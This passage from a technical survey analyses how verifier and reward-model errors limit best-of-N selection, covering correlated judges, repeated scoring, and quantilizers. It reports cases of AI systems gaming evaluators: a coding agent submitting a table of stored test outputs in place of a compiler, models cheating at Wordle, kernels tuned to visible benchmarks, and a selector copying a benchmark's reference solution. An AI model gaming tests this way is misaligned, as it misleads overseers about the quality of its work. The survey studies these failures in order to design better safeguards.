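In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the neural networks that predict human ratings. Both the OpenAssistant model, with 1.4 billion parameters, and Starling 7B-alpha looked fairly well behaved. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings did too. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings also found little. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

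These measurements are of scores, not errors, though light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because the errors were not independent.

More recent evidence suggests that the tail depends on what the generator has learned to produce. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models still often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a Qwen model to attack a Skywork reward model by finding token patterns with abnormally high scores, whether or not the text made sense. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed heavy tails. The errors were loopholes because they came from patterns the attacker had learned to repeat, although they might look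 like extreme noise to someone who saw only the scores.

The shape of the score distribution is also a poor guide to whether selection will fail. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy, which improved results across several tasks. But its scores run from 0 to 1, and "heavy-tailed" there means that many answers have scores near the maximum, which is a different property from the one in the theorems. In *Whether or Where?*, the spread of the top scores predicted no better than guessing where limiting the number of candidates would help. A measure that also used the answers' correctness predicted this very well.

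That paper tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than the average answer. For three of the reward models, accuracy fell as soon as there was any selection, and the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than a random one, by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. Independent noise can't make selection worse than a random choice, however heavy its tails, so the errors must have depended on whether the programs worked. The paper does not establish which feature of the programs was responsible. One of the three models was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores had looked light-tailed in 2024.

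## Whether repeated or additional checks remove the error

Scoring a plan repeatedly removes noise that varies from one scoring to the next, but not errors that persist across scorings. The effect of rescoring is therefore evidence of which kind of error is present.

Suppose two verifiers each misjudge 10% of answers. The noisy verifier makes its mistakes at random, independently on each call. A majority vote over five calls cuts its error rate to about 0.9%, because at least three of the five calls have to be wrong. The consistent verifier misjudges the same answers every time, so voting leaves its error rate at 10%.

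### A ceiling on what selection can achieve

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how a verifier's mistakes limit best-of-N. A model writes N answers to a question, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted answer at random. If the verifier accepts nothing, the attempt counts as a failure. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, $T$ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An answer is then both correct and accepted with probability $a = pT$, and accepted at all with probability $s = pT + (1-p)F$. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

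$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\bigl[1 - (1-s)^N\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The success rate therefore cannot exceed $a/s$, however many candidates there are.

Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then $a$ is 0.18, $s$ is 0.22 and the ceiling is about 82%. Calling the verifier five times per answer raises the ceiling to 99.5% if its errors are independent across calls, but doesn't change it if the verifier repeats the same errors each time.

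| Candidates | Chance that at least one is correct | Success with one call each, or five identical calls | Success with a majority of five fresh calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 89% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% | 98% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% | 99.5% |

The formula describes a single question, but questions vary a lot in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar therefore averages the formula over questions.

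When a system submits its top-scoring answer, its accuracy is limited instead by the precision among the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the average precision. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, selecting answers by one combined score from many judges and reward models gave a correct answer 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

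### When more votes lower precision

Real judges fall between the noisy verifier and the consistent one. Iyengar assigns each answer its own probability of being accepted on any one call. With enough calls, a majority vote accepts every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects every answer whose probability is below it. Voting therefore removes errors that the judge makes on fewer than half of its calls for an answer, but makes errors certain when the judge makes them on more than half.

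Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ calls accepts. For a given question, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of $F_k$ to $T_k$, so $k$ calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Extra votes do harm if they increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. In Iyengar's example, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other 40%, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the rest, voting doesn't change the acceptance rate for correct answers. With 40% of candidates correct, the ceiling then drops from 56% to 50%.

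Accepting more wrong answers does not by itself lower the ceiling. If the wrong answers stay the same but each correct answer passes a check 60% of the time, a majority vote over many checks accepts all the correct answers. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, even though more wrong answers get through.

Iyengar tested the condition on existing verdicts from eight AI judges that had graded answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to one of the eight at random, so nine calls were closer to a panel than to repeated calls to one judge. On MATH-500, one call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 5% and acceptance of correct answers by less than 3%, which meets the condition for harm. The ceiling fell on 61% of the questions.

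However, the harm was small. The average ceiling hardly moved, and the share of correct submissions changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The extra calls were mostly wasted. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and more votes from the same judges could not catch them.

GPQA gave the opposite result. Calling the judge nine times cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of correct submissions rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. Both benchmarks used the same types of judges and answering model, so the effect of repeated calls has to be measured on the task and cannot be inferred from the choice of judge alone.

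### Equal damage, unequal repairs

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) covers both random mistakes and a check that tests the wrong thing. A small language model answered each of 512 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K 32 times. Hou then used verifiers of different quality to select one answer per problem.

| Verifier | Correct answers after selection |
|---|---|
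| Perfect | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 |
| 30% flipped | 0.287 |
| 50% flipped | 0.211 |
| Checks only the answer's format | 0.213 |
| No selection | 0.209 |

A 10% flip rate causes so many wrong selections because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. If one answer in 32 is correct, the verifier will wrongly accept about three of the other 31. If the system then breaks ties at random, it will select the correct answer only about 27% of the time. The format check filters out very little because it looks for the tags that the prompt asks for, and the model nearly always supplies them.

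Heavy random flipping lowered accuracy as much as checking the wrong thing did, but the two errors need different fixes. If every call drew new flips, a majority vote of five calls would reduce a 30% flip rate to 16%, and a majority vote of 31 would reduce it to just below 1%. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, verdicts are random and no number of calls helps. A format check would give the same result however many times it was repeated, so the fix is to compare the answer itself with the solution.

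Hou did not test repeated calls, and they would not have removed the error in this experiment. The code determines each flip from the response text and a seed, so a second call with the same seed returns the same verdict. The "random" errors were therefore fixed for each response and would vary between calls only if each call used a new seed.

### Asking different evaluators

If one evaluator repeats its mistakes, a designer can add others and average their scores. This removes the mistakes that the evaluators don't share. Suppose $J$ evaluators have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average score has variance

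$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be equally precise. It cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.4, the average of a million evaluators is no more precise than that of 2.5 independent ones.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that tuning a language model to score well on one reward model often did not raise its score on another trained on the same data. Much of what the tuning exploited was therefore specific to one reward model, and averaging several reduced the problem. Ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training. Some reward hacking remained in every case because all the members made similar errors.

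Judges from different companies share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual performance and the performance expected if errors were independent.

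Some of these errors are disputable, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on RewardBench, a test of judges on which it was 93% accurate.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on picking the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops.

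| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models from three companies | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
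| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models were the most accurate judges, at 91 to 93%, and their errors were also the most alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had earlier found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but a second good judge is more likely to repeat the mistakes that remain. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, but could not establish whether the cause was shared training, literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

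The last column of the table measures precision, so it doesn't rank the panels by accuracy. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. The correlation between votes can also mislead about safety. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on items where judges strongly biased towards one answer position had backed the other response. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 on the affected data, so the panel looked more independent while its majority decisions became less reliable.

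### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If five judges all score confident answers 2 points too high, their scores and every measure of their disagreement are the same as they would be if the judges were accurate and confident answers really were 2 points better. Only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

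Averaging several judges' scores still helps somewhat. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on 32 candidate answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions. The full panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and its scores overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges clearly beat a plain average. The gain in correct answers was small partly because only 3% of the generator's answers were correct.

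A verifier's own figures can understate a system's error rate, as Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. They studied systems in which a cheap model answers, a second model checks the answer, and a stronger model replaces it if the check fails. In a version that also retrained the cheap model on the replacements, the error rate based on the verifier's checks was about 3% throughout, but the rate measured against known solutions was between 14 and 32%. The result is from a single training run, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain.

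The share of wrong answers the verifier accepted also depended on which model wrote them. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Iyengar found the same pattern for software tests, which passed 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. A precision ceiling measured with one generator may therefore not hold for another.

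When Rajput and colleagues used stronger verifiers on hard mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that were accepted fell from 42% to between 5 and 9%. But one of these verifiers rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers overall, including correct ones.

### Adding a check of another kind

Running a program provides evidence that reading its code does not. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, asked seven AI judges whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests. Changing one vote can reverse only a 4–3 decision, and 16% of the decisions were that close. Replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy on those decisions by 11 points.

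The rule that always replaced a judge on the majority side did better, raising accuracy over all programs from 82.4% to 85.6%. The partial test run alone scored 87.6%. Most of the panel's mistakes, 370 of 569, came in decisions with wider margins, where one dissenting vote can't change the outcome, however good its evidence. If judges share a blind spot, a designer who adds a better check should not let them outvote it.

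Shu's result overstates how well an unrelated check would do, because the partial tests came from the same suite that defined a correct program and so could never reject a program that the full suite would pass. The partial tests also weren't especially independent of the judges. Artificial checks with the same accuracy but randomly placed mistakes would have gained 14.6 points on the close decisions.

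*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general limit on how much further checks can improve the chosen plan. If plans have values between 0 and 1, the expected improvement is at most $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I$ is the information the checks provide about those values beyond what the selector already knows. A repeated check that always returns the same verdict provides no new information, so the limit is zero. New information can also be useless for selection. If all the leading answers to a question about an X-ray mention the same fracture, confirming the fracture does not help to choose between them.

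### Rescoring the winner

These results suggest a test for distinguishing fresh noise from persistent error. After a plan is selected as usual, the same evaluator scores it again, and then an unrelated evaluator scores it. The drop from the original score to the second score measures fresh noise. Any further drop under the unrelated evaluator measures error that the first evaluator repeats. Both drops must be averaged over many selections, because a single selected plan is weak evidence. If one evaluator is more lenient than the other, the difference between their average scores on randomly chosen plans must be subtracted from the second drop.

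The hundred-plan and loophole examples from earlier would give these average scores:

| Source of the error | Winning score | Same evaluator again | Accurate, unrelated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise, 100 plans | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Fixed quirks of the same size, 100 plans | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Half the variance from each, 100 plans | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| A loophole, 10,000 plans | 6 | 6 | −10 |

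*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) explains the theory behind the first drop. One new score of the winner is an unbiased estimate of the average score the evaluator would give it, provided the new score is independent of those used for the selection. If all the existing scores were used to choose the winner, no formula applied to them can guarantee an unbiased estimate of the value of that selection method, so the evaluator has to hold back a score or produce a new one.

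Repeated scores can easily fail to be independent. In Shah and Li's simulations, candidates had average scores between 0 and 1, and a correlation of only 0.1 between scores of the same candidate made the estimate about 0.04 too high. A correlation of 0.8 made it 0.24 too high. Shah and Li recommend using separate sessions and a random order of calls to reveal such correlations. Otherwise, a judge's temporary bias for or against a plan would look like a lasting error.

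The second drop is harder to measure because the unrelated evaluator must not share the first one's errors, which makes a leading model from another company a poor choice. Suppose the two evaluators' persistent errors follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of 0.56, the figure for the three leading judges. The second evaluator would repeat 56% of the winner's persistent error on average, so the drop would measure only the other 44%.

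A large second drop doesn't prove a loophole. Hu and Tang's self-rewriting systems would have shown such a drop on the held-out questions, even though their errors were mostly quirks of a small sample. Showing that a loophole is responsible requires finding a feature that the overrated winners share and testing it with an audit like the one in *MAWILE*.

The absence of a drop also does not prove that a plan is safe. A second evaluator that counts gigabytes with different software would also report 400 for the plan that deleted the backups, and both drops would be zero. The loss shows up only if someone checks whether the backups still exist.

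## Whether considering more candidates leads to more exploitation

Designers can control how many plans the system compares even when no available check removes an error. If the errors are normally distributed noise, a larger pool yields a better plan, though the overestimate of its value also grows slowly. On the second view, the winner's true value rises and then falls as the pool grows, because a large enough pool will contain a plan that uses a loophole. On the third view, the size of the pool matters only if the evaluator has a gap and the generator proposes plans that exploit it.

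A simple model shows where a fall would begin. Suppose a plan that outscores 80% of all plans is worth 0.8, a plan that outscores 90% is worth 0.9, and so on. The exception is a share $p$ of plans at the very top of the ranking, which use a loophole and are worth nothing. The best of $N$ plans then has an average true value of

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(1-p)^{N+1}$$

The first factor rises with $N$ as the best ordinary plan improves, and the second falls as a loophole plan becomes more likely. If one plan in 100 uses the loophole, the average climbs from 0.49 with one candidate to 0.81 with nine or ten, then drops to 0.36 with 100. The peak comes at roughly $1/\sqrt{p}$ candidates, so making the loophole a hundred times rarer allows only about ten times as many. (The one-in-1,000 loophole from earlier follows nearly the same rule, with a peak at around 35.)

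### Blind sampling and guided search

This model uses blind sampling, in which the generator produces every candidate without access to any scores, as in best-of-N. In a guided search, the scores of earlier candidates influence later ones.

A search that builds on partial success can find a loophole with far fewer candidates than blind sampling. Suppose exploiting the loophole takes ten particular choices, and the generator makes each of them independently one time in ten. Blind sampling produces all ten together about once in ten billion candidates. If each correct choice raises the score by itself, a search that settles the choices one at a time needs about ten tries for each, or about a hundred in all. The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to the risk of exploitation unless one also knows how the system produced them.

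Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. They expect errors to average out over the collection when candidates come from a process with no access to the score, but if a search can exploit the score, one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make it unusable. The first claim is reasonable for a designer choosing thousands of demonstrations to train on. It doesn't apply to best-of-N, which keeps only one plan, so errors can't average out.

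Guided search can also exploit an evaluator when it considers very few candidates. Wahi describes a production system that repeatedly revised its own prompt to score higher with an AI judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge rewarded. This raised the share of answers whose reasoning passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Memory has a similar effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five AI models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Three of them did. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. With memory, cheating in one game therefore makes cheating in the next more likely, whereas independent draws would not affect each other.

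### When true value peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one reward model as the true standard, trained other reward models on its preferences, and used those to select answers from N candidates. As N grew, the selected answer's score under the standard rose and then fell. Later researchers have often copied this experiment.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when this happens. Let $u$ be a plan's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ the average true value of plans at that percentile. Best-of-N selects percentile $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$, so the winner's average true value is

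$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

If this curve has a peak, it lies where the slope is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

Khalaf and colleagues call this value of $N$ the hacking threshold. They list four possible patterns: true value can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. An imperfect score does not by itself determine which pattern occurs.

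Their theorem that $f$ turns at most once for any bounded true values is too general. It holds if $r(u)$ turns at most once, but a loophole in the middle of the ranking can make $f$ turn twice. In the earlier case where the loophole plans scored 3, the winner is worth about 1.7 on average with 30 plans, 0.5 with 500 and 3.9 with 10,000. (Capping the true values and adding a constant, to meet the theorem's conditions, would not change this pattern.) So even if the winner's average value falls as candidates are added, adding still more can raise it.

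The rise and fall appears in practice. Khalaf and colleagues reproduced it with very small reward models trained on a larger one's preferences, and *From Curiosity to Caution* reports it for accuracy on GSM8K. It doesn't always happen, though. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) covers some datasets with reward hacking and others without it.

### More candidates for the robot arm

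Khattar and colleagues' robot arm is a better test for the question about safeguards, because they recorded broken safety rules as well as finished tasks. They varied N from 1 to 75 on 60 tasks. These are the results when they pooled the three faulty simulators:

| Candidates and verifier | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty simulators | 47.0% | 9.1% |
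| 75 candidates, clean simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Considering more candidates helped slightly even with a faulty verifier. But the faults prevented most of the possible improvement in safety, since violations fell by 1.2 points instead of 5.8.

The pooled figures combine opposite trends. Missed unsafe choices, where the simulator wrongly predicts no violation, increased with N under both faults in how the arm responds, from 17 to 50 under one and from 16 to 42 under the other. They remained rare, since the 400 episodes behind each figure could contain up to 16,000 decisions. In another test, Khattar and colleagues used the simulator with noisy object positions and allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. Decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. This test left out decisions where no candidate looked safe, and larger pools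 have fewer of those, so part of the rise may come from counting more decisions.

Results did get worse on some tasks when more candidates were considered. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. However, Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect, and the fall in safe completion is six episodes out of 50, which could be due to chance.

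In one of their tasks, placing a frying pan, disappointment occurred without circumvention. With noisy object positions, the winning movement's average score rose from 0.119 with 5 candidates to 0.196 with 75, but its score in the clean simulator stayed near zero, so the overestimate grew. The arm almost never finished the job, but it broke no safety rules.

Whether considering more candidates makes a safeguard more likely to fail depends on how the unsafe plans it misses score against the safe ones. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard any output a safety filter rejects and return the highest-scoring output that remains. Suppose 1% of the generator's outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates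 and 99% of the time with 500. If the unsafe outputs that pass have the same distribution of scores as the safe ones, a larger pool makes no difference.

In their language-model experiments, the danger grew with N mainly because an unsafe output that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one. This supports the second view, but only for safeguards that already let some unsafe plans through.

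### Longer searches by coding agents

Coding agents usually run guided searches, because they can see their test results and revise the program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, which the written specification also required. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

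Nearly every agent eventually passed almost all the visible tests. The gap persisted with longer search and grew in several settings, most clearly among the worst cases. For one search method, which follows a single line of revisions and keeps the best version so far, the typical gap changed less as search continued but stayed above zero.

The clearest case of selection favouring a loophole came from a task to write a C compiler. During one search, the agent first produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that returned stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. Rerunning the tests would have given the same result. A single hidden test would probably have exposed the table, so this case supports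 the second and third views equally well.

The gap also increased with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though the fit is loose ($R^2$ = 0.21). Program size is a property of the task, so this result is not really about the number of candidates. Tasks with under 10,000 lines had 53 visible tests on average, and tasks with over 25,000 lines had 54, although the larger programs were about nine times as long. The visible tests therefore checked a much smaller part of the larger programs, which would explain the larger gap under the third view.

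A gap can arise without cheating. In a typical database task, the agent wrote separate code for each type of query and passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts didn't share the information that combined queries need. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say it wasn't deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. They also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision using a different set of tests. No search had used SpecBench's visible tests to improve the compiler, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs.

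When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can do the work but lacked the signal, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

An earlier study by the same company, Weco AI, measured the effect of search length more directly. Three models tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of kernels that ran faster in isolation was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that sped up real training. After 100 steps, it was 57.8 points higher. Some of this growth could come from kernels that at first improved on neither measure and later improved only on the visible one, speed in isolation. The score would then be more misleading, but the kernels would be no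 worse in use.

### Selection that does not see the test score

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found no increase in reward hacking. Its agents worked on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. At each turn, a generator proposed four or eight actions, and a second model picked one before the agent ran anything. The success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for the smaller generator with eight candidates, and from 73.3% to 76.7% for the larger one.

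An AI judge then searched all 2,300 successful attempts for reward hacking, such as editing the tests or copying the published solution. It found 17 cases:

| Candidates per turn | Successful attempts | Reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

The rate for all attempts with selection was 0.7%. With so few cases, the study could easily miss a moderate change in either direction. Selection also shortened the attempts, which limited the increase in candidates. The larger generator averaged about 70 turns alone and 34 turns with eight candidates per turn and the Kimi-K3 selector, so it proposed about four times as many actions per attempt with selection.

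Two features of the design made reward hacking less likely. Bhandari and colleagues prompted the selector to choose the action that would make genuine progress, and they never gave it the score from the final tests. An action that would fool those tests therefore had no advantage unless it also looked like progress. This happened in one case, when the selector chose to look up the benchmark's public code on the grounds that the task's source probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that led to the reference solution.

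The study strongly suggests that comparing more options does not always lead to more cheating, but it provides only weak evidence about what happens when a system selects directly on the score that cheating would raise.

### Selecting agents on hidden results

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026) that reward hacking fell over a long series of selections. Their system rewrites the code of an AI research agent, which improves programs using visible scores. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the agent's results on hidden data. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

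Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the selection. They measured how much of each kernel's apparent improvement remained in real training. The original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the agent from step 85 in 32%. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years also hacked in 39%.

Hidden results are a plausible reason for the decline, since an agent that exploits visible scores gains nothing on hidden data by doing so. But Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites were responsible. One rewrite added a reminder to every coding prompt that the final scoring would use data the model couldn't see. The sample is also small, as the percentages correspond to a decline from about 21 cases to 12.

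This result conflicts with a simple version of the second view, that any long search for higher scores increases exploitation, but it fits a narrower version, that the search increases whatever is rewarded by the score used for selection.

### Softer selection

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a system can select less sharply. Soft best-of-N picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

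where $s_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda = 10$, a candidate that scores 1.0 is about 2.7 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.9.

Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. Their method, HedgeTune, compares scores with true values on a sample of answers to find the $\lambda$ or $N$ at which the average true value stops rising. In a test where they reversed the relationship between score and true value for the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates up. When the score always conflicted with the true value, the best setting was no selection.

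HedgeTune needs true values at least once, and it can only account for errors that appear in its sample. If one answer in 1,000 uses a loophole, a sample of 100 answers will miss it about 90% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead penalizes unfamiliar answers by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from each score, and accuracy on GSM8K then keeps rising as N increases. The penalty could still miss a loophole in answers that look familiar.

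With 75 candidates, soft selection also helped the robot arm:

| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, top scorer | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top scorer | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The rows use different values of $\lambda$, each the best of four that Khattar and colleagues tried. Each value was chosen by its noisy score on the same episodes used to measure the improvement, so the true improvements are probably somewhat smaller than reported.

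### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, limits selection without measuring true value. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those experienced staff would propose, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ by score. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it formally as a draw from the top $q$-quantile of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility.

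To see why this limits harm, draw $N$ plans from the trusted distribution, keep the $qN$ with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. Let $c(p) \ge 0$ be the harm that plan $p$ would do. Each plan that remains has a $1/(qN)$ chance of selection, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{\text{kept}} c(p_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{\text{all}} c(p_i)\right] = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}[c(p)]$$

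The inequality holds because the discarded plans can only add harm to the sum. The proof makes no assumption about the scores, which affect only which plans remain, so the bound is the same whether the evaluator's errors are fresh noise, fixed quirks or loopholes. If one trusted plan in 1,000 is harmful and $q$ is 10%, the quantilizer picks a harmful plan at most 1% of the time, even from a pool of a billion plans.

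Best-of-N is the case where $q = 1/N$. Its expected harm is at most $N$ times that of a random plan, so the guarantee weakens with every extra candidate. A quantilizer avoids this by keeping $q$ fixed.

Applied to a very large pool with the one-in-1,000 loophole, quantilizers give these results:

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of a loophole plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.6 |
| 3% | 3% | 1.9 |
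| 1% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −10 |

Selecting more sharply helps at first and then fails badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting the risk level can seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. Everitt and colleagues use a fixed score threshold in their own version and leave open how an agent could set it for itself.

When the errors are only noise, this protection lowers the expected value of the chosen plan. With the hundred plans and bell-curve noise from earlier, a random pick from the top ten is worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.77 for the top scorer.

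A quantilizer also depends heavily on its trusted distribution. If a fifth of the trusted plans are harmful, a $q$ of 10% gives no guarantee against choosing a harmful one. Wachi and colleagues use chi-squared divergence to limit how far selection may depart from the outputs that pass a filter. They likewise note that this restricts how much selection can amplify the filter's mistakes but cannot remove them. Their limit is also looser. If a quantilizer has a $q$ of 10% and one trusted plan in 1,000 is harmful, their limit would allow it to choose a harmful plan almost 10% of the time instead of 1%.

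Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. The robot arm can make 40 decisions in an episode. If each had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about a third of episodes would include at least one harmful choice. Applying the quantilizer once, to plans for the whole episode, would avoid this, but would require a trusted distribution of complete episodes.

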